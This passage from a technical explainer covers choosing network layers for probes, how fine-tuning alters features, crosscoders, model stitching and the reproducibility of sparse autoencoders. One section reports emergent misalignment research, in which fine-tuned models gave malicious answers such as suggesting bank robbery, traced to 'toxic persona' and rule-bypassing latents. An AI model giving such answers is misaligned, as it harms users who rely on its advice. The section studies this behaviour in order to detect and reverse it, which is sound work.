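A second experiment gives better evidence because it changes only the test images. The researchers trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on similar photographs with noise, blur or snow added, or with the contrast altered. As the damage became more severe, the best layer was earlier in the network. More room for improvement could explain a larger gain, but not a change in which layer was best. An engineer who expects the images in use to be worse than the training images therefore has a reason to try earlier layers.

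### No best depth for every model

The pattern is less regular in models that process video. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on three tasks: classifying cooking activities, classifying human actions, and sorting videos of human actions into groups. An intermediate layer did better than the last one in 14 of the 21 comparisons, but only 7 of those gains were larger than one percentage point, and the smallest was 0.06. These are again oracle figures.

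The results for classifying human actions show how much the best depth varied.

| Model | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 14 of 42 | 80.2% | 70.8% |
| PE-AV Large | 1 of 4 | 92.8% | 89.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 23 of 24 | 81.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 28 of 28 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues suggest that the best depth to read from depends on what a model was trained to produce. Gemma 4 was trained to generate text and Qwen3-VL-Embedding to produce embeddings, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this. Following the rule of reading a language model 60% of the way through would have been a poor choice for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, even though it is built on a language model.

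Many models also process the last layer's activations further, for instance by projecting them into another space, before they return an embedding. The best single layer beat this default output in 11 of the 21 comparisons. (The study's text gives 100, but its table shows 11.) For Gemma 4, the default output was only 18.8% accurate on human actions. For X-CLIP and LCO-Embedding, the default output beat every layer on all three tasks. The default output and the last layer are therefore separate candidates, and both are worth testing.

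Searching for videos with a text query favoured late layers much more consistently. The researchers tried every combination of a text layer and a video layer in five models on two datasets. The best combination was always at or near the end. In every model except X-CLIP, the default output scored within 0.01 of the best combination on a scale from 0 to 1. Search depends on text and video sharing one space, and a model's last steps put them there.

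Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also tested ways to choose a layer without labels. They measured each choice by its regret, the score of the best layer minus the score of the chosen one. The most successful method was to pick the layer with the highest RankMe, a measure of how many directions a layer's activations effectively use. RankMe is based on the same kind of entropy that Skean and colleagues calculated, and it equals 10 when the activations spread evenly over ten directions. This method had an average regret of 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 for always choosing the last layer. It beat the last layer in 8 comparisons, tied in 9 and lost in 4. It is therefore a reasonable choice without labels, but it doesn't reliably find the best layer.

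### Combining several layers

An engineer can avoid choosing one layer by giving the classifier features from several. In 2022, Evci and colleagues developed Head2Toe, which uses the target task's labels to select useful features from all the layers of a frozen network. Its gains were larger when the target data differed more from the pretraining data.

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* proposes LOES, a method that selects whole layers instead of single features. It works on 20% of the training data.

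1. Fit a simple linear predictor of the labels to each layer, and select the layer with the best score. The score also favours layers whose activations spread evenly over many directions.
2. For every other layer, remove the part of its activations that the selected layers can already predict.
3. Measure how well the remainder predicts what is still unexplained about the labels, with a penalty for layers that resemble those already selected. Add the best layer to the selection.
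4. Repeat until there are three or four layers, then join their activations into one list and train a linear classifier on it.

Using three selected layers of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, raised accuracy in recognising car models from 48.6% to 60.9%, but raised accuracy on a small version of ImageNet only from 93.7% to 94.3%. The selected layers also varied greatly with the task. In a speech network, they were the first four layers for detecting fake recordings and middle layers for recognising emotions.

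It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from careful selection. On two text tasks, four layers chosen at random recovered more than 90% of the improvement that LOES made over the last layer. Accuracy on one task was 78.1% with the last layer, 93.9% with four random layers and 94.5% with LOES. Selection seems to matter more when the alternative is a set of similar layers. On car models, joining the last three layers of DINOv2 gave 50.1%, compared with 60.1% for the three selected layers. Random layers probably do well because they come from different depths, so their information overlaps less.

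The study's average relative gain from selection was about 8% for CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained on large and varied collections, but over 10% for each of the three networks pretrained only on versions of ImageNet. These results don't support its conclusion that selection becomes more valuable as pretraining data grow, which rests on the idea that models trained on broad data keep useful features in earlier layers. The probes of separate modules also showed smaller joint gains in the vision models pretrained on more data. Broad pretraining may change which layers are useful while making the choice less important.

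Ulanovski and colleagues combined all the layers of a language model using a small network that passes information between each layer's average activations and those of a few other layers. They report an average gain of 33 points over the last layer on five classification tasks.

| What the classifier uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 55% |
| A learned weighted sum of all layers | 56% |
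| Best single layer | 63% |
| Last layer, with a small nonlinear network | 80% |
| All layers, with the trained network that connects them | 88% |

Training a small nonlinear network on the last layer alone therefore achieves about 25 of the 33 points. The last layer still contained the information, but the simpler classifier couldn't extract it. Using all the layers added about 8 points, a substantial gain. A weighted sum of the layers hardly helped, perhaps because adding them together mixes their features, whereas concatenating them keeps the features separate.

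A trained combination of layers can also overfit its training data. Ulanovski and colleagues trained one to judge how similar two ordinary sentences are, then applied it unchanged to sentences from biomedical papers. On those sentences, it did worse than the best single layer in all four models, and worse than the last layer in two. A nonlinear network trained on the last layer offered no consistent benefit on similarity tasks either.

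### Choosing a layer on validation data

No depth or module is best for every model and task, so the dependable way to choose is to compare a few candidates on labelled data from the target task. With a frozen network this takes little compute, because one pass over the data produces the activations of every layer, and only a small classifier for each candidate needs training.

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. If the system will face a distribution shift, such as photographs from a new camera, make the validation set resemble the data it will meet in use.
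2. Choose the candidates in advance. A sensible list includes the model's default output, the last layer's residual stream, the fixed rule for that kind of model, and the feedforward input and activations at several depths.
3. Average the tokens in the same way for every candidate, and train the same kind of classifier on each, adjusting its settings separately.
4. Compare the candidates on the validation set, and repeat with different divisions of the training and validation data to see how much the scores vary. Keep the default output or the fixed rule unless another candidate beats it by more than that variation.
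5. Join the best candidate with two or three layers from other depths, and keep the combination only if it improves the validation score by a similar margin.
6. Retrain the chosen classifier on the training and validation data together, and use the test set once, to estimate its accuracy.

The size of the validation set limits how many candidates are worth comparing. With 100 validation examples and an accuracy near 80%, scores vary by about 4 points by chance, which is more than most of the gains in these studies. With a set that small, it is better to compare only the default output, the last layer and the fixed rule, or to use the fixed rule without a search.

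## What changes inside a network when it is fine-tuned?

A frozen network keeps the features it learned on its base task. Fine-tuning can improve performance on the target task by creating features that the network lacked or by connecting existing features to new outputs.

The table of animals in the first section shows the difference. Suppose an output detects stripes by summing the two units. To tell the zebra from the tiger, training only needs to change the output weights from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which gives 2 for the zebra and −2 for the tiger and leaves the features unchanged. But no weighted sum of the two units can separate the cats from the other animals with a single threshold, so recognising cats requires a new feature from the network's earlier layers.

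### Adapting CLIP with its weights frozen

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, looked for new features in CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions. They used a version whose image encoder is a 12-layer vision transformer with 768 dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 49,152 latents on the residual stream after layer 11. Their SAE, PatchSAE, processes each patch of an image separately, so it shows where a latent is active. For example, the same latent was active on the hens in two pictures of different styles.

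CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors for captions that name each class and picking the closest. To check that the latents mattered, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, and setting every latent to zero reduced it to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Ablating the latents most often active for each class lowered accuracy sharply, whereas ablating the same number of random latents, or of latents common to the whole dataset, made little difference until the number was large.

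Next, Lim and colleagues compared CLIP before and after adapting it with MaPLe. This method adds a few learnable tokens to the early layers of both the image and text encoders, and trains them on a few pictures per class while CLIP's own weights stay fixed. They did this for 11 datasets, training on half of the classes in each.

For each class, a latent counts as kept if it was highly active both before and after adaptation, lost if its activity went from high to low, and gained if it went from low to high. The table gives the average number of latents per class for four datasets.

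| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kept | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Human actions | 66.6% | 81.1% | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

Accuracy on flowers rose by almost 32 points, although the most active latents hardly changed. When Lim and colleagues kept only the same number of top latents for each class in both networks, the adapted network was more accurate than the original. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from connecting existing concepts to the right classes. The satellite images, which differ most from ordinary photographs, were the exception. Some of the latents gained there were specific to the classes that improved.

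Results on the other half of each dataset's classes, which MaPLe did not train on, provide some further support. Accuracy on these classes fell in 4 of the 11 datasets. For car models it dropped from 66.5% to 60.6%, although each class lost an average of only 0.12 latents and gained only 0.16. A change of connections could explain the drop, because connections that suit one set of cars may not suit another.

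The evidence still doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from new connections. Lim and colleagues measured how far the latents overlapped, but they didn't divide the gain in accuracy between changed features and changed connections. They also counted the patches each latent was active on, which leaves out how strongly it was active. And an SAE trained on the original CLIP can describe the adapted network only in terms of CLIP's existing directions, so a new direction could end up in the reconstruction error or be spread over several old latents. They repeated the ablations with an SAE trained on an adapted network, with similar results. But that network was adapted to ImageNet, where accuracy rose by only about 4 points and there was less change to find.

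The frozen weights limit the conclusion even more. The added tokens can influence the image patches only through CLIP's existing attention layers, which gives the model little capacity to build new features. The study is therefore good evidence about this kind of adaptation, but not about fine-tuning that updates every weight.

### Strengthening a direction that already exists

Fine-tuning does change the weights in research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a language model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law and other subjects. A model trained on bad car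 maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

To find out what had changed, they used model diffing, which means comparing a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning.

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's pretraining data.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour, and measured how much each latent's average activation had increased.
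3. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original model with each one. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten latents most.

The most powerful latent was named the "toxic persona" latent because it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

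Wang and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a bad character because this makes the advice more likely, and the character's other behaviour becomes more likely too. On this account, fine-tuning on a narrow task has broad effects because it strengthens a feature that already influences many outputs.

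Ordinary pretraining texts activate the direction, and steering with it affects the original model, which is good evidence that it existed before fine-tuning. But the SAE was trained before fine-tuning, so this method couldn't have found an entirely new direction. The result shows that strengthening an old feature can produce the behaviour, but leaves open whether fine-tuning also created something new.

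The misalignment also disappeared quickly, which suggests that fine-tuning had built little from scratch. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. The general misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code therefore seem partly separate.

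In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with a better comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the subject alone would cancel out. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. In these copies, latents for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's rules had become more active, while latents for refusal and empathy had become less active.

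Most of the latents that changed greatly had no obvious connection to misalignment, and the size of a latent's change did not predict its effect when used for steering. Ranking latents by how much they changed is therefore only a first step in finding the ones that matter. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of the latents, and a fifth of these caused misalignment. Latents chosen at random from the same list of large changes almost never did.

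Steering also doesn't reproduce what fine-tuning does. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Subtracting a direction from a fine-tuned model is a better test of whether the model relies on that direction. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting one latent reduced misalignment to about 1%. But in both that model and Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment when used for steering did not reliably remove it.

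*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models. This fits the idea that fine-tuning uses something the models already have, because there would be less reason to expect similar directions if each model had to learn a new feature. But the behaviour may be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment and its reversal were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and may partly be artefacts of the data and the evaluation.

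### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

To look for new features, researchers need a dictionary of directions learned from both models. A crosscoder provides one. It is an SAE that takes the activations of both the base model and the fine-tuned model as input. Each latent has one activation, f, but two directions, b for the base model and c for the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder reconstructs the base model's activations as the sum of f × b over all latents, and the fine-tuned model's as the sum of f × c. If b has shrunk to zero and c has not, the latent appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. If b and c have similar lengths, the two models appear to share the latent.

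*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this test can mislabel an old concept as new. The original crosscoder penalises the total strength of its latents, f × (‖b‖ + ‖c‖), which causes two errors.

The first is an extreme form of the shrinkage that affects ordinary SAEs. Suppose a concept has strength 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. With λ = 0.2, the penalty lowers each reconstructed strength by 0.1, to 0 and 0.9. The latent then appears new, although fine-tuning only made an existing concept ten times stronger.

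The other error can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. If its strength is 1 in each, a single shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and two separate latents, one for each model, also add 2. Because the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent, the crosscoder may represent one unchanged concept as one that disappeared and another that emerged. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of latents, with identical directions.

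Comparing how much of a latent is left in each model's reconstruction error can detect the first error. In the example, the crosscoder misses 0.1 of the concept in both models, so the ratio is 1. A latent passes only if this ratio is below 0.2. A similar comparison of the two reconstructions, with a limit of 0.5, detects the other error.

The original crosscoder design, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, produced 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed these checks. A version called BatchTopK largely avoids the shrinkage by limiting how many latents can be active. The limit also discourages duplicates, because two separate latents take up two places and a shared one takes up only one. Most of BatchTopK's chat-specific latents passed. They included latents for false statements by the user, for questions about the model's own feelings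 and for several kinds of harmful request.

To test whether these latents matter, Minder and colleagues also added them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap over the first nine words or word pieces they measured in each answer, and 59% over whole answers. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model, the top half closed 50% of the gap over those nine words or word pieces, and the bottom half only 6%. Over whole answers, however, the reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the latents did.

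Even a latent that passes every check may represent an old concept that now activates on different inputs, rather than one learned in fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish the two. Steering the base model along the latent's direction can help, because if this already produces the behaviour, fine-tuning did not have to create it from nothing.

A crosscoder can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that narrow fine-tuning alters activations only slightly and on few inputs, so using latents for the change reduces a crosscoder's loss less than using them to reconstruct the many common features that both models share. They reserve 80% of the latents for differences and add a loss term for how well those latents predict the fine-tuned activations minus the base ones. Across ten fine-tuned models,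 including several with emergent misalignment, they report finding latents that control the new behaviour. Their method did better than other SAE-based methods and about as well as methods that don't use SAEs.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a related remedy: forcing a tenth of the latents to use the same direction in both models. These latents capture much of what the models share, so the rest can capture differences. Shared features can also be overcounted when the models differ greatly. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two architectures and reports that some latents counted as shared pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. The usual test can't detect this because it compares only the lengths of the direction vectors.

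### Units that change their labels

Researchers can see the changes more directly in single units, because fine-tuning starts with the same units and each one can be labelled before and after. Zhou and colleagues used network dissection to label the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They took a network trained to recognise ImageNet objects and fine-tuned it to recognise scenes from the Places collection. They also fine-tuned a network trained on Places to recognise ImageNet objects.

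139 units (54%) kept their labels when a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places, and 135 (53%) did in the opposite direction. The fine-tuned networks were about as accurate as networks trained from scratch but learned faster.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places by what their old and new concepts had in common. Many took on concepts that looked like their old ones. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures.

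| What the two concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colours | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

This suggests that fine-tuning can modify an existing feature as well as keep one or create one. A white-dog detector probably already responds to pale, irregular patches, so training may need to adjust it only slightly before it responds to falling water.

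The numbers may overstate how much the units changed. A unit takes the label of its best-scoring concept, so when two concepts have nearly equal scores, a small adjustment can change the label. Some units changed labels several times before settling, and a few might have changed labels even if training had continued on the original task. The similarities are also easy to find after the fact, since most pairs of concepts share some shape, texture or colour.

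### Spare units and the speed of adaptation

If fine-tuning adapts existing units, the number of units the network was already using may matter. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small networks that learned to add two numbers modulo 31, where the count returns to 0 after 30. Such networks represent each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and add the angles.

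Sager and colleagues trained two versions of a network that do addition by the same method but use their units differently. A unit's learning signal is the gradient, or slope, of the loss with respect to its incoming weights, before the training algorithm turns it into a change in those weights. In the version trained ordinarily, some units in the first hidden layer received a much stronger signal than others, and those with a weak signal ended up with little influence on the next layer. In the other version, they rescaled the gradients so that every unit in that layer received a signal of the same size.

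They measured the difference by calculating the effective number of units, (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the length of unit j's outgoing weight vector. Four units with lengths 3, 3, 1 and 1 count as 64/20, or 3.2 units. Of the layer's 256 units, the ordinary network effectively used about 154 and the equalised one about 254. The ordinary network's circuit was concentrated, with about 84 units nearly unused, while the equalised network's was distributed.

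They then fine-tuned all the weights on a new operation and counted how many passes through the training data it took to reach 90% accuracy on unseen problems.

| Starting point | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated addition circuit | 640 | 1,800 |
| Distributed addition circuit | 1,540 | 1,940 |
| Random weights | 1,410 | 1,200 |

Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently. The concentrated network learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the distributed one, which was no faster than a new network. About two thirds of the difference between the two networks came from the concentrated network's nearly unused units. When Sager and colleagues removed these units, accuracy on addition did not change, but learning subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652.

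Multiplication doesn't share addition's frequencies, and both pretrained networks learned it more slowly than a new network did. When the new task needed only a different output, such as the sum plus 7, both learned it 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than a new network, and neither was consistently faster than the other. These results match the distinction in the table of animals. Spare units help when the task needs new combinations of existing features, but not when new connections to the output are enough.

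A concentrated circuit also tolerates the random loss of units less well. These are small networks that perform exact arithmetic, so it is unclear how much spare units matter in a large image or language model.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) includes experiments with a similar spare unit. The network starts with all its old features and one extra unit whose weights are close to zero. Old features are commonly protected by penalising weights for moving away from their pretrained values. The extra unit can turn towards almost any new feature with little penalty, because its input weights can stay small while its output weight grows. A network trained from random weights fitted the training data almost perfectly but did much worse on test data, so the old features helped the fine-tuned network both learn and generalise.

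### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good enough. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares updating every layer with training only a linear output layer on frozen features. Full fine-tuning does better when the test data resemble the target task's training data, but it can do worse under a large distribution shift.

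Suppose a network has a stripe feature f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ is the signal from stripes in daytime photographs and x₂ is the signal from stripes at night. Pretraining set both b₁ and b₂ to 1. The output is v × f, and the correct output for a striped animal is 2 at any time of day. But all the new training photographs were taken in daytime, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

| Training method | b₁ | b₂ | v | Output by day | Output at night |
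|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All weights, starting from v = 0 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Output weight first, then all weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When training updates all the weights together, b₁ and v grow until their product is 2. Training never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in every photograph. The final v suits the stronger daytime feature but is too small for the unchanged night feature. A lower learning rate doesn't prevent this, because with very small steps b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at the same weights however slow it is.

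The remedy is to train the output layer first, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. By the second stage, the output layer already fits the features reasonably well, so the errors are smaller and the features change less. In the example, the first stage leaves no error to correct, but frozen features rarely fit a real task that well, so the second stage can still improve them. The 2022 study found that this method was more accurate than full fine-tuning both on familiar data and under distribution shift.

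The remedy works only if the pretrained features are also good for the shifted data. If b₂ had been 0 after pretraining, no choice of v could have detected stripes at night, and protecting the features would have preserved the fault.

Another option is to fine-tune some layers and freeze the rest. Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning language models mostly changed the upper layers. That alone doesn't show which layers to freeze, because the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones that need to change. In 2022, Yoonho Lee and colleagues found that tuning a well-chosen subset of layers could match or beat tuning them all, and that the best subset depended on the distribution shift. For blurred or noisy images, tuning only the first few layers worked best, probably because blur changes how edges and textures look but not which objects they form, so the later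 features can stay as they are once the early layers have adjusted. If the images are familiar and only the labels are new, the output layer is a more sensible place to start.

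## Does an explanation of one network hold for another?

Labelling a network's units or latents is expensive. *Group-SAE* (2024), which proposes a way to train SAEs with less computation, notes that interpreting the latents can cost thousands of dollars even with automated methods. Developers often retrain, enlarge or fine-tune their models, so an explanation is much more useful if it also holds for the next version.

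### Neurons with a counterpart in another network

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The highest of thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly rotating the other model's layers. A neuron counted as universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5.

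In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear meaning, such as a particular word, a position in the text or medical writing, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had neurons. The networks compared had the same size and training data, and networks that differ in either would probably share fewer neurons.

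Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested five copies of GPT-2 small from the same public collection at three points in training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next point tested. The share depends heavily on the cut-off for counting a neuron as universal. At the last point, it was 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. The study is a useful check on the earlier result, but it is not a replication on new networks.

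Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions a lot, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, because the others are about 94% of the feedforward neurons. It needs confirming before anyone concludes that the model's predictions depend mostly on universal neurons.

Labels for one network's neurons are therefore mostly useless for a network trained from a new random start. Fine-tuning is different because it starts with the original network's units, and about half the AlexNet units described in the last section kept their labels.

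### Mapping one model's directions onto another's

Directions in two networks may correspond even when their neurons don't. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by fitting two maps between the residual streams of a small model and a larger one from the same family. A list of activations a becomes aU + u when mapped up to the larger model and aV + v when mapped down to the smaller one, where U and V are matrices and u and v are constant offsets. Training minimises the error of each map and also penalises any change in activations after they are mapped to the other model and back.

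The researchers tested the maps by running one model up to the chosen layer, mapping its activations into a second model, and running the second model from there. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one (lower is better). The combination performed about as well as the small model and gained almost nothing from the larger one. With the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

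The maps can carry three kinds of explanation:

- A linear probe with weights w reads the larger model's activations after they have gone through the map down, so its weights for the larger model are Vw.
- A steering vector s goes through the map up and becomes sU. It doesn't need the offset u, because it is a change in activations.
- An SAE needs both maps. If its encoder is ReLU(aW) and its decoder is zD, the transferred SAE has encoder weights VW and decoder weights DU, plus offsets.

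Suppose the small model has the two units in the table of animals, and the larger model has three units. The map down adds the larger model's first and third units to get the small model's unit 1, and copies the larger model's second unit to get unit 2. The stripe probe (1, 1) then becomes (1, 1, 1) in the larger model. Yao and colleagues' distinction between a classifier's weights and a change in activations matters in practice here, because the two need different maps.

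SAEs became much less accurate when Chen and colleagues transferred them without further training. The table shows how much of the variance in the activations the transferred SAEs did not explain.

| Models | Original SAE, smaller model | Transferred SAE, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% |

One reason is that the transferred directions can span no more dimensions than the small model has, so they cannot cover all of the larger model's space.

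A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE that started from random weights, even counting the computation needed to fit the maps. But by the study's estimates, a full training run for the small SAE takes about two thirds as much computation as one for the larger SAE. The method therefore saves computation only if the small SAE already exists or is wanted for another purpose.

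### Which directions transfer badly

Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model's activations was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few SAE latents did less well, especially on tasks about programming and human languages, until Chen and colleagues retrained them on the same latents.

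Steering gave much more uneven results. Chen and colleagues made vectors that push Gemma 2 to answer in a given language, then measured how often the 9-billion-parameter model did so.

| Language | Vector made in the 9B model | Vector transferred from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The averages over all 20 languages, about 32% and 22%, hide these differences. Transfer tended to work better for languages that are common in ordinary web text. For French, the transferred vector even beat the larger model's own, though the 9% suggests that something went wrong with the original vector. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they fitted the maps on ordinary text, without the special tokens that mark turns in a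 conversation.

They also compared structural features, such as the last comma in a list, with semantic ones, such as food. A language model rewrote sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. They classified SAE latents that were active for every version as structural and the rest as semantic. To measure transfer, they compared each latent's estimated effect on the next word in the two models. Structural latents mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings, which a smaller model can't supply.

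All these pairs came from the same family and used the same tokens, so the results don't show that directions would transfer between unrelated models.

### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train one SAE on several models at once, so that each latent needs only one label. The crosscoders that Minder and colleagues studied do this for a base model and its fine-tuned version. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) does it for three very different networks: DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP's image and text encoders.

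Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three networks share one list of 8,192 latents. For a picture and its caption, SPARC adds the three encoders' scores for each latent and keeps the highest-scoring latents active in all three networks. Training also requires the latent activations from one network to reconstruct the activations of the others.

SPARC forces three networks to use the same latents. On a large collection of labelled photographs, the concepts behind a latent agreed across networks with a score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method without this constraint. With SPARC, 84.4% of latents were in use in all three networks and the rest in none. When each network chose its own active latents, 48.8% were in use in only two of the three.

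Much of this agreement is by design, because SPARC makes the networks activate the same latents. A high score therefore doesn't show that they had independently learned the same features. The shared dictionary is still useful, because a researcher can label the "bus" latent once and then see where DINO detects buses, even though DINO was never trained on text.

### Repeating the training of an SAE

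If an SAE finds a network's real features, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

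Different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents, and those trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for SAEs with more latents and larger after longer training. SAEs that penalise total activation were more stable than the newer kind that keeps a fixed number of latents active.

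Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing description of a latent therefore doesn't guarantee that another SAE would have found the same one. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. This may partly explain any similarity between latents in different SAEs from that collection.

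### How directions can transfer when latents don't repeat

Stitching transfers an SAE's existing latents to another model, which works if the two models' spaces correspond. Retraining instead tests whether an SAE would learn the same latents again.

One SAE might learn the three directions in the section on superposition, 120 degrees apart in a plane, while a second learns the three opposite directions. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two active latents, so if the activations are spread evenly, training would favor neither set. But the highest similarity between a latent in one set and any latent in the other is 0.5, so none would count as shared, even though a map between two models could carry either set perfectly.

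Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in real SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time. Many latents reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the test was easier because it compared only decoder directions, and the SAEs were smaller.

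The individual directions of the unstable latents changed between SAEs, but together they covered much the same subspace. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even with four times as many removed to make up for how rarely they are active. Their descriptions were also more often about fragments of words, and 38.9% contained "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

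Training a few SAEs first, then labelling the latents that reappear, is therefore sensible. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such latents, and after brief further training these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. But a latent that reappears may still be a product of the method, since all the SAEs have the same kind of penalty or limit.

### Reusing an SAE after fine-tuning

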